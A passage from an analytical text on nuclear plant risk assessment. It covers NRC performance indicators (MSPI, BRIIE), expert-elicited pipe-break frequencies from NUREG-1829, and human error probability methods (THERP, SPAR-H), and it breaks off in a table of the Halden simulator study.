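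NRC staff proposed the cap after a trial at 20 reactors, described in *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results* (NUREG-1816, 2005). They estimated that 17 to 24% of systems had at least one failure mode for which one more failure than expected would cause a White rating.

The cap is half the White threshold, which leaves the other half for time out of service during repairs. If the diesel trains have the same B of 0.0003 and the reactor runs for 24,000 hours in three years, that half allows 40 extra hours out of service. The cap also matches an NRC guideline for what counts as a small risk when a plant changes how long it may leave equipment out of service.

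Consider the example plant again, counting only failures to start. If the diesels perform exactly at the baseline, the cap reduces the chance of a false alarm from 39% (the chance of at least one failure in 100 starts) to 9% (the chance of at least two). But if the diesels become four times as likely to fail, the cap also reduces the chance of a White, from 87% to 60%.

The staff wanted a cap that would not cause the index to miss more real declines. The example suggests that the index will unavoidably miss some at plants where one failure used to be enough to signal a decline, though a lasting problem could still show up in later quarters. The staff also tried a different prior that mixed one distribution for normal equipment with another for degraded equipment. It worked well in early tests, but they considered it too complicated to introduce at the time.

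### The limit on many failures

Conversely, some systems matter so little to a particular plant's core damage frequency that even a long run of failures barely changes the index. In 11% of the pilot plants' systems, every component would have needed more than 20 failures in three years to cause a White. NRC staff were concerned that so many failures could indicate a wider problem, such as poor maintenance, that also affected other systems.

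The guideline therefore sets a separate limit on the number of failures, $F_m$, for each group of similar components in a system:

$F_m = 4.65\,F_e + 4.2$

where $F_e$ is the number of failures that the baseline predicts for that group in three years. Exceeding the limit makes the system White, whatever its effect on core damage frequency.

For the two diesels, the baseline predicts 0.5 failures in 100 starts, 0.3 failures to take their load or run for the first hour, and 0.16 failures in another 200 hours of running. The total of 0.96 gives a limit of 8.7, so the system would not turn White until the ninth failure, even though eight failures is already more than eight times the expected number.

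The limit is even looser for equipment that rarely fails. If the baseline predicts 0.1 failures, the plant can have four, which is forty times as many, and stay under the limit. The staff made the limit hard to reach so that false alarms would be rare. About a third of the pilot systems would reach it before the risk threshold, so for those systems it is the main protection against missing a decline in performance.

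### What the pilot showed

The pilot tested the index's inputs as well as its formula. NRC staff found data-entry errors, including failures or demands that owners had counted twice. Some plants' failure and demand counts did not match their records in the industry database. Several baselines for total unavailability were lower than the part due to unplanned work alone. Owners corrected most of the errors before their final submissions.

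Staff also recalculated the index with NRC risk models that they had improved during the pilot. For values above 10⁻⁷, the results generally agreed with those from the owners' models within a factor of three. With the NRC models, 37 of the 100 systems were performing worse than the baseline, compared with 39 with the owners' models. This agreement is reassuring about the choice of risk model, although a factor of three can easily change a system's colour when its index is near a threshold.

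The staff compared the index's treatment of 77 component failures with an older indicator and with inspection findings to judge false alarms and missed declines. The older indicator measured only unavailability and mostly used the same thresholds at every plant. An NRC tally lists 35 failures under "agreement". Every available measure was Green for 34 of them. For the other, the index was White without the cap and Green with it.

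The staff concluded that the new index was better than the old one and kept both kinds of error as low as possible. The pilot supports the first claim more strongly than the second. When both indicators are Green, they may have missed the same decline, and nobody had an independent list of plants whose equipment had got worse.

### An index for the whole industry

The MSPI covers the equipment that responds to an upset, so the NRC also needed a measure of how often upsets happen. Idaho National Laboratory's *Baseline Risk Index for Initiating Events* (2007) describes an index, BRIIE, that combines the records of all plants. It covers nine kinds of initiating event at boiling-water reactors and ten at pressurised-water reactors. These events account for about 60% of the core damage risk from events inside the plant, compared with less than 20% for those covered by the previous indicators.

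Each year, the NRC first compares the number of events of each kind with a prediction limit. If the baseline for loss of outside power is 0.04 per critical year and the industry runs for 90 critical years, the expected number is 3.6. The chance of eight or more is about 3%, so eight losses in one year would suggest that something had changed. With ten such limits, each with a 3% chance of a false alarm, about a quarter of years would have at least one false alarm.

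The NRC then multiplies the change in each event's frequency by the event's Birnbaum importance, which for an initiating event is the probability that it leads to core damage, and adds up the results. This helps distinguish unusual counts from dangerous ones. A rise in simple reactor trips may push the count over its limit but add little risk, while a smaller rise in losses of offsite power adds more.

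The Baseline Risk Index for Initiating Events (BRIIE) can detect an industry-wide decline in performance that no single plant's record would show, but it can't identify a plant that is getting worse while the others improve.

### When the baseline stays still

NRC policy treats the industry's performance in 1995–1997 as acceptable, so the MSPI's baseline was supposed to represent those years. In the pilot, staff found that the draft baseline values dated from the 1970s to the early 1990s. Those values predicted 177 failures at the pilot plants over three years, but the plants had 72.

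Data for 1995–1997 were incomplete, so the staff substituted failure rates from 1999–2001, which predicted 83.5 failures. They tested 16 failure modes for a trend between the two periods and found a significant trend in only one. The 2013 guideline uses the same rates and says they "remain fixed".

The industry has changed since then. The baseline for a diesel failing to start is 0.005, but the NRC's 2020 update has a mean of 0.0022. A plant whose diesels fail twice as often as today's average would still perform slightly better than the baseline.

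Good reliability can also offset long outages, because the formula adds the two terms. If none of its diesels fails to start, the example plant has an unreliability term of −1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The diesels could then be out of service for about 200 hours more than the baseline before the system turned White.

A fixed baseline still has advantages. If the NRC updated it after every improvement, owners could receive a White rating for performance that the agency had once considered acceptable, and about half of plants would always be worse than average. A moving baseline would also follow any slow decline across the industry. A fixed baseline is suitable for deciding whether risk is acceptable, but current averages are better for detecting that one plant has fallen behind.

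An owner who adds a maintenance task can raise the plant's baseline for planned unavailability after evaluating and documenting the change. Definitions have also changed. Since revisions in 2011, the failure of a diesel's fuel transfer pump can count as a failure of the diesel to run. Unless the 1999–2001 baseline data already included such failures, owners now count a slightly wider range of failures than the baseline covers.

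### Does the score change what plants report?

The people who report failures for the MSPI work for the company that receives the score. At the plant with two diesels, the first failure to start has no consequences for the colour but the second turns the system White, so the owner has a strong reason to question whether the second event counts. The Nuclear Energy Institute guideline leaves some room for judgement:

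| Event | Counts as a failure? |
| --- | --- |
| A diesel fails its test after maintenance because of that maintenance | No, if staff find the problem before returning it to service |
| A worker accidentally trips a pump during a test | No, if the trip is obvious at once, staff report it promptly and it causes no damage |
| Staff discover a fault that would have stopped a pump from starting | Yes, even if nobody had tried to start it |
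| Operators stop a pump because its performance is getting worse | Yes, unless an evaluation shows it would have kept running long enough |
| Operators could have restored a failed pump quickly | Yes |

Most of these rules are sensible. A maintenance mistake that staff correct before returning a diesel to service is weak evidence about whether it would start in an emergency. The exception for accidental trips also encourages workers to report them promptly. But counting discovered faults can discourage thorough investigation, since each additional defect mechanics find may add a failure to the owner's score.

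Owners can also influence the denominator, because they may estimate how often they test equipment and have to revise an estimate only when the total for a group changes by more than 25%. If the diesels started 100 times but the estimate was still 125, two failures would give a probability of 0.0112 instead of 0.0126. That error is too small to turn the example plant Green, but it could change the color of a plant closer to the threshold.

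Owners who do not count a failure after maintenance must document why, and NRC inspectors can examine the records. A ruling in *Archived FAQ* (2007), a collection of answers about the indicators, requires owners to revise incorrect data "regardless of the cause".

The NRC listed "unintended consequences" among the questions for the pilot, but the industry's later figures do not show whether reporting changed. Idaho National Laboratory's *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, which covers 1998 to 2020, reports that emergency power diesels became less likely to fail to start over the last ten years of that period, and less likely to fail to take their load and run for the first hour. Either better maintenance or a growing reluctance to call an event a failure would produce these trends.

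The number of starts per reactor year also rose, which can reduce the failure probability per start if diesels mostly break while standing idle. The additional starts cannot explain all of the improvement, because the number of failures to take load and run per reactor year also fell. The laboratory's staff code the failures themselves, which should limit the effect of owners' classifications, but they still depend on the owners' written descriptions.

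Licensee event reports offer a partial check. An owner would find it hard to explain away a diesel generator that failed during a real loss of offsite power, so a similar improvement in performance during those events would suggest that the equipment had really become more reliable. But such events are rare, and confirming even a halving of the failure probability could take many years of data.

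## Pipe-break frequencies where almost no failures have been seen

Losses of offsite power are rare at any one plant, but enough have occurred across the industry to estimate their frequency from a count. No large break in the pipes that carry a reactor's cooling water had ever occurred when the NRC reviewed the record in 2008, yet every PRA needs a frequency for such breaks.

A loss-of-coolant accident is a breach that lets cooling water out faster than the plant's normal supply can replace it. NRC rules require emergency cooling that can cope with a complete, instant break of the largest pipe, which is about 30 inches across at most pressurised-water reactors. In the early 2000s, NRC staff considered easing the rules for the biggest breaks. To decide which break sizes the eased rules should cover, they needed estimates of how quickly the frequency falls as breaks get larger. The NRC's *Estimating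 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008), usually cited as NUREG-1829, provides these estimates using a panel of experts.

### What a record of zero shows

Nearly all the small breaks that have happened were ruptures of the thin tubes inside steam generators. William Galyean, a member of the panel, counted no pipe breaks leaking more than 100 gallons a minute in 2,647 reactor years of American operation up to April 2003. The Jeffreys estimate, which adds half a failure to the count, gives 0.5/2,647, or about 0.00019 per reactor year.

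That figure looks more informative than it is. The distribution behind it, Gamma(0.5, 2,647 years), has a 90% range from 0.0000007 to 0.0007, a factor of about a thousand. We can also ask how likely the clean record would be under different true frequencies:

| True frequency per reactor year | Chance of no break in 2,647 years |
| --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 7% |
| 0.0001 | 77% |
| 0.00001 | 97% |
| 0.000001 | 99.7% |

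The record is fairly good evidence against frequencies above about one in 900 years, but it hardly distinguishes one in ten thousand years from one in a million. The half failure in the prior determines where the mean falls within that range.

The estimate is also the same for every size of break. There have been no 3-inch or 30-inch breaks, so 0.5/T gives 0.00019 for both, although engineers would expect 30-inch breaks to be much rarer. Waiting for more data won't help either, because a hundred reactors would have to run for 5,000 years without a break to bring the estimate down to one in a million.

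### Earlier estimates from pipelines and leaks

WASH-1400 had fewer than 200 reactor years of operating experience to draw on, so it based its pipe-break frequencies on those of oil and gas pipelines, adjusted for the length of pipe in a reactor. These frequencies were probably too high, because pipelines have looser quality control and are sometimes hit by construction machinery.

In 1999, an NRC study of initiating events, NUREG/CR-5750, used reactor data instead. For small breaks, its analysts updated the WASH-1400 estimate with the years that had since passed without one. For medium and large breaks, they counted leaks, which are much more common, and multiplied the leak frequency by the chance that a leaking pipe breaks:

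chance of a break = 2.5/(pipe diameter in millimetres)

This gives 0.025 for a 100 mm pipe and 0.01 for a 250 mm pipe. The analysts kept 0.01 for all larger pipes to be cautious. They also divided the leak rate at boiling-water reactors by 20, because plants had largely controlled the stress corrosion that cracked many of their pipes around 1980.

Counting precursors is a sensible way to get more out of a record without breaks, but most of the difficulty then lies in estimating the conversion factor. The formula came from work on fatigue cracks and may not hold for corrosion. The method also misses pipes that break without leaking first. At the Surry plant in Virginia in 1986, flowing water had thinned an 18-inch feedwater pipe until it burst, and hydrogen explosions later broke pipes at Hamaoka in Japan and Brunsbüttel in Germany. The study also put all breaks above 6 inches into one group,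 so it did not help staff who wanted to treat a 10-inch break differently from a 30-inch one.

### Choosing and training the panel

NRC staff first tried the procedure on themselves. They found that people misunderstood a questionnaire when nobody went through it with them, and that a single forecast covering 35 years was too hard to make. They then listed 55 people for the real panel, approached 25 and chose 12. The members came from reactor vendors, a plant owner, consultancies, national laboratories and the Swedish and German nuclear safety bodies, and each had at least 25 years of relevant experience.

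The panel defined six classes of break by the flow of water needed to replace the loss, with lower limits from 100 to 500,000 gallons a minute. Each class includes all the larger ones. The members knew more about metal than about water flow, so the staff converted the flows to hole sizes.

The panel considered only breaks in pipes, vessels and other parts that do not move. It left out stuck-open valves, earthquakes and other rare loads, and features found at only one or two plants. An analyst therefore has to add the frequency of accidents from stuck valves and failed pump seals separately.

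At the first meeting, panel members and some of the staff practised on questions with known answers, such as how many American men were aged 65 or over. They gave a middle estimate and a range that should have had a 90% chance of containing the truth:

| Type of question | Ranges containing the true answer |
| --- | --- |
| One population figure | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Rates of six chronic illnesses | 55 of 90 (61%) |
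| Ratios of those rates between older age groups | 69 of 96 (72%) |
| Ratios of those rates between younger age groups | 68 of 96 (71%) |

Overall, about 69% of the ranges contained the answer. The exercise showed the usual overconfidence, which the staff later tried to correct. The staff also took the results as support for asking about ratios instead of absolute frequencies, but this evidence is weak because the same few people answered every question and did best on one about an absolute number.

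### Base cases and ratios

Ratios need something to start from, so the panel defined five base cases, each a particular pipe system with a particular kind of damage. Two were at boiling-water reactors and three at pressurised-water reactors. One, for example, was cracking in the 30-inch hot leg, the pipe that takes heated water out of a pressurised-water reactor. Four members separately estimated the frequencies:

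- Galyean started with 0.00019 per year and shared it out among systems in proportion to their recorded cracks and leaks. For each larger class of break, he divided the frequency by about three.
- Bengt Lydell started with individual welds. He multiplied the rate at which staff found defects by the chance that a defect would become a break, then added up the welds in each system.
- David Harris and Vic Chapman used probabilistic fracture mechanics, which simulates many cracks with varying sizes, stresses and material properties to see how often one grows into a break.

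In Galyean's method, the sixth class is about 300 times rarer than the first. This decrease in frequency was an assumption. It agreed with earlier estimates, but it cannot be tested against a record with no breaks.

The simulations do not require any observed breaks, but their results are very sensitive to their inputs. In one earlier comparison, the calculated chance that a leaking crack would break the pipe differed by up to five orders of magnitude between cracks in tough pipe metal and cracks in less tough weld metal. Most panel members who used the base cases chose the ones based on operating experience.

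The NRC illustrates the next step with an imaginary panel member who compares the system that removes heat from a reactor after shutdown with cracking in the hot leg. The member judges the system 100 times as likely to have a break of the smallest class, then 50, 20, 10 and 5 times as likely for the next four. For the largest class the ratio is zero, because the system's pipes are too small to release that much water. If the hot-leg base case had a frequency of 10⁻⁷ per year for the smallest class, the system's frequency would be 10⁻⁵ per year. The member repeats this for every important system and adds the results to estimate the frequencies for the whole reactor.

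Each ratio had a middle value, a lower bound and an upper bound, with a 5% chance of the truth lying beyond each bound. Members answered in separate day-long interviews, which reduced group pressure, and had to explain their reasons. They could revise their answers after a meeting where staff presented everyone's results. The experts behind IEEE 500, by contrast, answered only in writing.

### Correcting for overconfidence

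The staff treated each set of three values as points on a lognormal distribution, with different widths above and below the median. They then widened the distributions of panel members whose ranges were unusually narrow.

This correction increases the mean as well as the range. If the median stays fixed, raising an error factor from 10 to 30 more than triples the mean. The staff found that widening every member's distribution could raise the results by more than they thought the evidence supported, while making no correction lowered the results only modestly. Their compromise is reasonable, but it assumes that the members with the narrowest ranges were overconfident, when some of them may have known more than the others.

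### Two ways to average experts

The individual estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, so the choice of average mattered more than any other step in the analysis. The staff used the geometric mean, which multiplies the $n$ estimates together and takes the $n$th root. The arithmetic mean adds them and divides by $n$. An invented panel of five shows how far apart the two can be:

| Estimates per year | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
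| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The same without the highest | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The first row, with the lowest changed to 10⁻¹² | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

In the first row, the arithmetic mean is 22 times the geometric mean, and one expert's estimate accounts for 90% of the arithmetic mean. The staff preferred the geometric mean because it was close to the panel's median, was not dominated by any extreme member, and agreed better with operating experience and earlier estimates. In the last row, however, one very optimistic expert's estimate lowers the geometric mean by a factor of six and leaves the arithmetic mean unchanged.

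The argument for the arithmetic mean is that a PRA uses the number to calculate an expected accident frequency. If an analyst thinks the five experts are equally likely to be right, there is a 20% chance that the frequency is 10⁻⁴, which alone contributes 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the expected frequency of breaks. The geometric mean, 10⁻⁶, is one twentieth of that contribution. An analyst can defend the geometric mean as a summary of what the panel believes as a group, but an expected accident frequency needs something closer to the arithmetic mean, unless there is a reason to give less weight to the expert with the highest estimate.

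Geometric means also do not add up, which is awkward in a PRA because analysts routinely add frequencies. For the smallest class of break at pressurised-water reactors, the panel's mean frequency is 0.0037 per year for steam generator tubes and 0.0019 for everything else. These sum to 0.0056, but the published total is 0.0073. The most likely reason is that the geometric mean of a set of totals is generally larger than the sum of the geometric means of their parts. Arithmetic means would match exactly if the same people had answered both questions.

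Neither average can correct an error that the experts share. All twelve had the same base cases and the same crack database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among twelve independent studies would be.

Review of the report was slow. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2004), recommended that the NRC revise the draft before seeking public comment. Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, considered ways of combining the experts' judgements and recommended testing how much the choice mattered. The NRC released the draft in October 2005 through its *Notice of Availability of Draft Report for Comment* (2005).

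The final version presents the geometric means as the summary results but also gives tables based on the arithmetic mean and on a mixture of the experts' distributions, both of which can give much higher frequencies. The staff declined to recommend one set for all purposes and left the choice to users, so the dispute remained unsettled. This approach is honest about the uncertainty, but it means two analysts can correctly cite the same report for quite different frequencies.

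### The panel's results

These summary results are per calendar year and apply to reactors with about 25 years of operation. The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Flow in gallons per minute | Boiling-water: hole size | Mean | Range | Pressurised-water: hole size | Mean | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 100 | ½ in | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.3 × 10⁻³ | ½ in | 7.3 × 10⁻³ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.3 × 10⁻² |
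| Over 1,500 | 1⅞ in | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1⅝ in | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Over 5,000 | 3¼ in | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 in | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Over 25,000 | 7 in | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 in | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Over 100,000 | 18 in | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁹ to 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 14 in | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
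| Over 500,000 | 41 in | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.3 × 10⁻¹² to 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 31 in | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ to 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

No pipe at a boiling-water reactor is big enough for the last row, which would require the reactor vessel itself to fail.

For breaks above 7 inches at pressurised-water reactors, the panel's mean frequency is about 120 times lower than the 0.00019 per reactor-year estimated from an operating record with no such breaks. The difference comes from engineering judgement about cracks and pipe sizes. The record is consistent with the panel's mean, but it would also be consistent with a frequency a hundred times higher, which would give about a 65% chance of no break in 2,647 reactor-years.

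The panel's estimates for the smallest class can be compared with actual events up to the end of 2006. For boiling-water reactors, the NRC's estimate from events alone was 0.00055 per year, against the panel's 0.00065. For steam generator tubes, the two figures were 0.0032 and 0.0037. This close agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because many members had anchored their answers to operating experience. For other small breaks at pressurised-water reactors, the panel's figure was almost five times the one from events. Members were worried about stress corrosion, which had only recently begun to appear in nickel-alloy parts.

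To compare the results with the older studies, we have to subtract each class from the one before, because those studies gave separate frequencies for small, medium and large breaks. The figures below are means in hundred-thousandths per year:

| | WASH-1400 | NUREG/CR-5750 | Panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boiling-water, small | 300 | 40 | 52 |
| Boiling-water, medium | 80 | 2.6 | 10 |
| Boiling-water, large | 30 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
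| Pressurised-water, small, without steam generator tubes | 300 | 40 | 130 |
| Pressurised-water, medium | 80 | 3.0 | 62 |
| Pressurised-water, large | 30 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The panel's large-break row is for holes above 7 inches, the closest match to the 1999 study's 6 inches. The two sets of large-break estimates agree within a factor of about three, which the NRC found somewhat surprising because the methods were so different. The sets are not wholly independent, since Galyean worked on both and his method for the panel cited the same earlier research on how break frequency falls with pipe size. The biggest change is in medium breaks at pressurised-water reactors, which the panel estimated to be about 20 times as frequent as the 1999 study did, partly because of the new corrosion problem and partly because of ageing in pipes of that size.

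### How the industry table uses the panel

The NRC took the medium and large break frequencies in its 2007 table from the draft, more than a year before the final version came out. For small breaks at pressurised-water reactors, it used recorded events instead. Its 2020 update covers loss-of-coolant accidents in Appendix C with the other initiating events, and again bases the frequencies of smaller breaks more on event counts.

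To turn the panel's results into rows of a table, the analyst also has to match the six classes to a PRA's small, medium and large breaks, decide which average to use, and replace the panel's distribution with a gamma. For breaks above 7 inches at pressurised-water reactors, a gamma with the panel's mean and 95th percentile has a shape parameter of about 0.5, but one with the panel's mean and median has a shape parameter of about 0.26.

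The first version is roughly Gamma(0.5, 310,000 years). A plant that updated it with 40 years of clean operation would lower its estimate by about 0.01%, so the update is pointless. It would be more troubling if a large break happened at some plant after 5,000 reactor years. The update would only triple the estimate, to about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, although one break in 5,000 years is a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Under this prior, the chance of any break in that time was less than 1%. Engineers would surely, and rightly, conclude that the panel had missed something and start again.

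### Checks with newer tools and data

The NRC dropped the proposed rule on large breaks in 2016 but revived the idea in 2024, partly because plant operators wanted to use more highly enriched fuel. In *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates* (2025), Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues therefore checked the panel's work in two ways.

The first was to rerun three of the five base cases with a newer fracture mechanics program, Extremely Low Probability of Rupture (xLPR), splitting one of them by pipe size. Most simulated welds never crack, so for pressurised-water reactors the program simulates only those that do and weights each run. If 3 welds in 1,000 would crack within 80 years, 300 runs with a crack replace 100,000 ordinary ones. For boiling-water reactors, the team had no suitable model of how cracks begin, so it cautiously assumed that every weld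 was cracked from the first day.

None of the simulated cracks in the hot leg led to a loss-of-coolant accident, even with stresses modelled on a weld that had leaked at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina in 2000. As with the operating record, there were no failures to count, so the team could report only an upper limit. A few runs produced breaks in the other pipes. In the surge line, which connects the hot leg to the tank that controls pressure, the first small break came after about 35 years and the first larger ones after about 75.

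All the results were within or below the range of the original base cases, but that range was so wide that this is a weak test. Harris's estimate for the smallest class of break in one boiling-water system was 0.0092 per year at 25 years. At that rate, the 710 boiling-water reactor years in the 1999 study would have produced six or seven such breaks, but there were none.

The second check used records of cracks and leaks in pipes wider than 6 inches from 2005 to mid-2024. Sallaberry and colleagues estimated how often each weld develops a defect and multiplied that by the chance that a defect leads to a loss-of-coolant accident. For the three largest classes, the frequencies were at least ten times lower than the panel's. They attribute this to better water chemistry, more inspections, more resistant materials and treatments that reduce stress in the welds. Many panel members had predicted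 that plants would control the new corrosion problem within about 15 years, and this result suggests they were right.

But the team obtained the second factor in the multiplication by dividing the panel's accident frequencies by the earlier rate of defects. If defects have become ten times rarer, the new accident frequency will be ten times lower than the old one, whether or not the panel was right about how often a cracked pipe breaks. The new data are good evidence that fewer pipes are cracking, but the estimate of how often a crack becomes a large break is still a judgement from the early 2000s. Lydell, who supplied one of the original sets of base cases, was also one of the check's five authors.

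## Human error probabilities and the thin data behind them

Risk analysts also need a probability of operator failure for each important action, such as starting a spare pump by hand. Operators make mistakes far more often than large pipes break, so the main problem is turning those mistakes into probabilities, not a shortage of them.

Most mistakes leave no record, because the person or a colleague notices and corrects them. Opportunities for error are even harder to count, because plants don't log every time an operator reads a gauge the way they log diesel starts. The chance of a misreading also depends on the labels, the operator's training and what else is happening in the room, so we may learn little about an accident from an average over ordinary days. The errors that matter most in a PRA come after an initiating event, when a crew may face a situation none of them has met outside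 training.

Analysts estimate human error probabilities using human reliability analysis (HRA). The NUCLARR database held some of these probabilities alongside its hardware data, but many of the figures used in the United States originated in one handbook.

### The THERP handbook

Guttmann and Swain's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1983) sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). An analyst using it works in five steps:

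1. Break the task into small steps, such as noticing an alarm, reading a procedure and turning a switch.
2. Look up an error probability for each step in the handbook's tables.
3. Adjust it for stress and experience.
4. Adjust it again if an error in one step makes an error in the next more likely.
5. Combine the steps in an event tree, with credit for any chance to notice and correct an error.

Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, give many of the values in the tables:

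| Error | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Crew fails to diagnose an abnormal event within 20 minutes | 0.1 |
| Crew fails to diagnose it within 30 minutes | 0.01 |
| Crew fails to diagnose it within an hour | 0.001 |
| Operator follows a step in a short written procedure incorrectly | 0.001 |
| Operator picks the wrong valve, though the right one has a clear label and stands apart | 0.001 |
| Operator picks the wrong valve where the labels are unclear | 0.01 |

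Suppose a crew has 30 minutes to realise that a tank is running low, and must then follow a written step and open a badly labelled valve. The error probabilities are about 0.01 for the diagnosis, 0.001 for the written step and 0.01 for the valve, which add up to 0.021. A better label would reduce the total to 0.012. If the crew had only 20 minutes, the error probability for the diagnosis alone would be 0.1. The estimate can therefore depend more on an engineer's calculation of how fast the tank drains than on anything the analyst knows about the operators.

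The fourth step deals with dependence. If an operator misunderstands the situation, the same misunderstanding may spoil the next task too. THERP has five levels of dependence, and each has a formula that turns the ordinary error probability $N$ of the second task into its probability given that the first task has failed:

| Dependence | Formula | Result if $N$ = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | $N$ | 0.001 |
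| Low | $(1 + 19N)/20$ | 0.051 |
| Moderate | $(1 + 6N)/7$ | 0.14 |
| High | $(1 + N)/2$ | 0.50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

Even low dependence makes the second error about fifty times as likely here. For any small $N$, the probability of a second error given the first is close to 1/20, 1/7 or 1/2, so the result depends almost entirely on which level of dependence the analyst chooses and hardly at all on the looked-up probability. Without such a rule, an analyst could multiply the probabilities of several errors by the same crew and get an absurdly small number. But the round fractions look like a convention, and I would not expect observed error counts to produce them.

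The handbook gives an error probability of 0.25 for diagnosis under extreme stress, but the evidence for that condition is weak. As Boring and Blackman report, the handbook itself states that there are few data on people under extreme stress, because such experiments are difficult and raise ethical problems, and that performance varies widely.

### SPAR-H as a calculation

A full THERP analysis takes training and time. Idaho National Laboratory therefore developed a simpler method for the NRC, which it released in 1995 and revised in 1999 and 2005. The current name, SPAR-H, comes from the SPAR models. The analyst does the following:

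1. Decide whether the task involves diagnosis, which has a nominal error probability of 0.01, or action, which has 0.001. Many tasks involve both.
2. Rate eight performance-shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes.
3. Multiply the nominal probability by the multiplier for each rating.
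4. If three or more of the factors are worse than nominal, apply an adjustment that keeps the answer below one.
5. Add the results for diagnosis and action, and allow for dependence on earlier errors.

With a nominal probability $N$ and a product of multipliers $C$, the adjusted probability is

$\dfrac{N C}{N(C-1)+1}$

A diagnosis made with barely adequate time (a multiplier of 10), high stress (2) and moderate complexity (2) has a combined multiplier of 40. Applied to the base probability of 0.01, this gives a raw error probability of 0.4, which the adjustment lowers to 0.4/(0.01 × 39 + 1), or 0.29. An action under the same conditions would add about 0.04.

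An error probability of this size can dominate a small accident model. At the invented plant in the first section, the path in which power is available but the pump fails had a frequency of 0.00008 per year. If the crew could connect a spare pump, and their probability of error was 0.01, that path would contribute almost nothing and the total would be about 0.000017 per year. With an error probability of 0.29, the total would be 0.000039 per year, more than twice as high.

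The adjustment is equivalent to multiplying the odds of an error by $C$ instead of multiplying its probability. That is sensible in itself, but applying it only when at least three factors are bad has an odd effect. If time is barely adequate (×10) and the displays are poor (×10), the adjustment doesn't apply, and the probability of a diagnosis error is 0.01 × 100 = 1. Adding high stress triggers the adjustment, which lowers the probability to 0.67.

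### Where the multipliers came from

The SPAR-H manuals did not clearly explain where the multipliers came from. Boring and Blackman, both of Idaho National Laboratory, reconstructed their origin twelve years after the first release. HEART and CREAM, which appear in this selection from their findings, are European methods that also use performance-shaping factors.

| SPAR-H value | Origin |
| --- | --- |
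| Diagnosis, 0.01 | THERP's value for a diagnosis within 30 minutes |
| Action, 0.001 | WASH-1400's value for operating a switch in error, and several THERP tables |
| Barely adequate time, × 10 | THERP's value for 20 minutes, compared with 30 |
| High stress, × 2 | THERP's multiplier for skilled staff with a heavy workload |
| Moderate complexity, × 2 | THERP's value for four simultaneous alarms, compared with three |
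| Poor work processes, × 2 or × 5 | HEART and expert judgement |
| Good work processes, × 0.8 or × 0.5 | CREAM and expert judgement |
| Procedures organised by symptom, × 0.5 | Expert judgement |

Every number in the worked example comes from THERP, but THERP's tables do not support multiplying them together. In the 1995 version, complexity, stress and workload were a single factor that also covered time. When time was adequate, its largest multiplier was 5, which would have given the diagnosis in the example an error probability of 0.05. The 1999 revision split the factor into three, each with its own multiplier. If a task is stressful because it is complicated and rushed, its error probability is now multiplied by all three. The 2005 manual acknowledges that the factors may overlap and that their effects may not multiply.

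Other values changed substantially between versions. In 1995 the developers had no data on poor teamwork, so they judged it about as harmful as having no procedures and gave both a multiplier of 10. By 2005 the multiplier for missing procedures was 50. Poor work processes had replaced poor teamwork, with a multiplier of 2 for diagnosis and 5 for action. The developers may have had good reasons for each change, but the multipliers for two conditions they once considered about equally harmful now differed by a factor of 10 to 25.

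This history limits what we can infer from agreement between HRA methods. ASEP, a quicker method that the NRC commissioned in 1987, is a simplified THERP, and SPAR-H grew out of both. If the three give similar answers, they may only be repeating the same THERP value, as the older hardware tables repeated WASH-1400's figure for diesels. One of the checks an NRC guide recommends is to compare probabilities with those in other analyses, but this check is weak where the analyses share the same source.

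### Fourteen crews in a simulator

Earlier tests of HRA methods mostly compared the methods with each other, according to *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study*. The study it describes compared the methods' predictions with what crews did. The full results are in the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014).

Fourteen crews of licensed operators worked through four emergencies in a full-scale control room simulator at Halden in Norway. Two involved a ruptured steam generator tube and two a loss of the water that feeds the steam generators, each in an easier and a harder version. Because of simulator problems, only ten crews' results counted for the loss of feedwater. Thirteen teams of analysts received detailed descriptions of the emergencies and produced fourteen analyses predicting how the crews would do. The analysts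 did not know the crews' results, and the assessors did not see them until they had finished reviewing the analyses.

These are some of the results. The ranges follow from the counts and a Jeffreys prior.

| Task | Crews that failed | 90% range for the error probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start emergency cooling in time, with false level readings | 7 of 10 | 0.44 to 0.88 |
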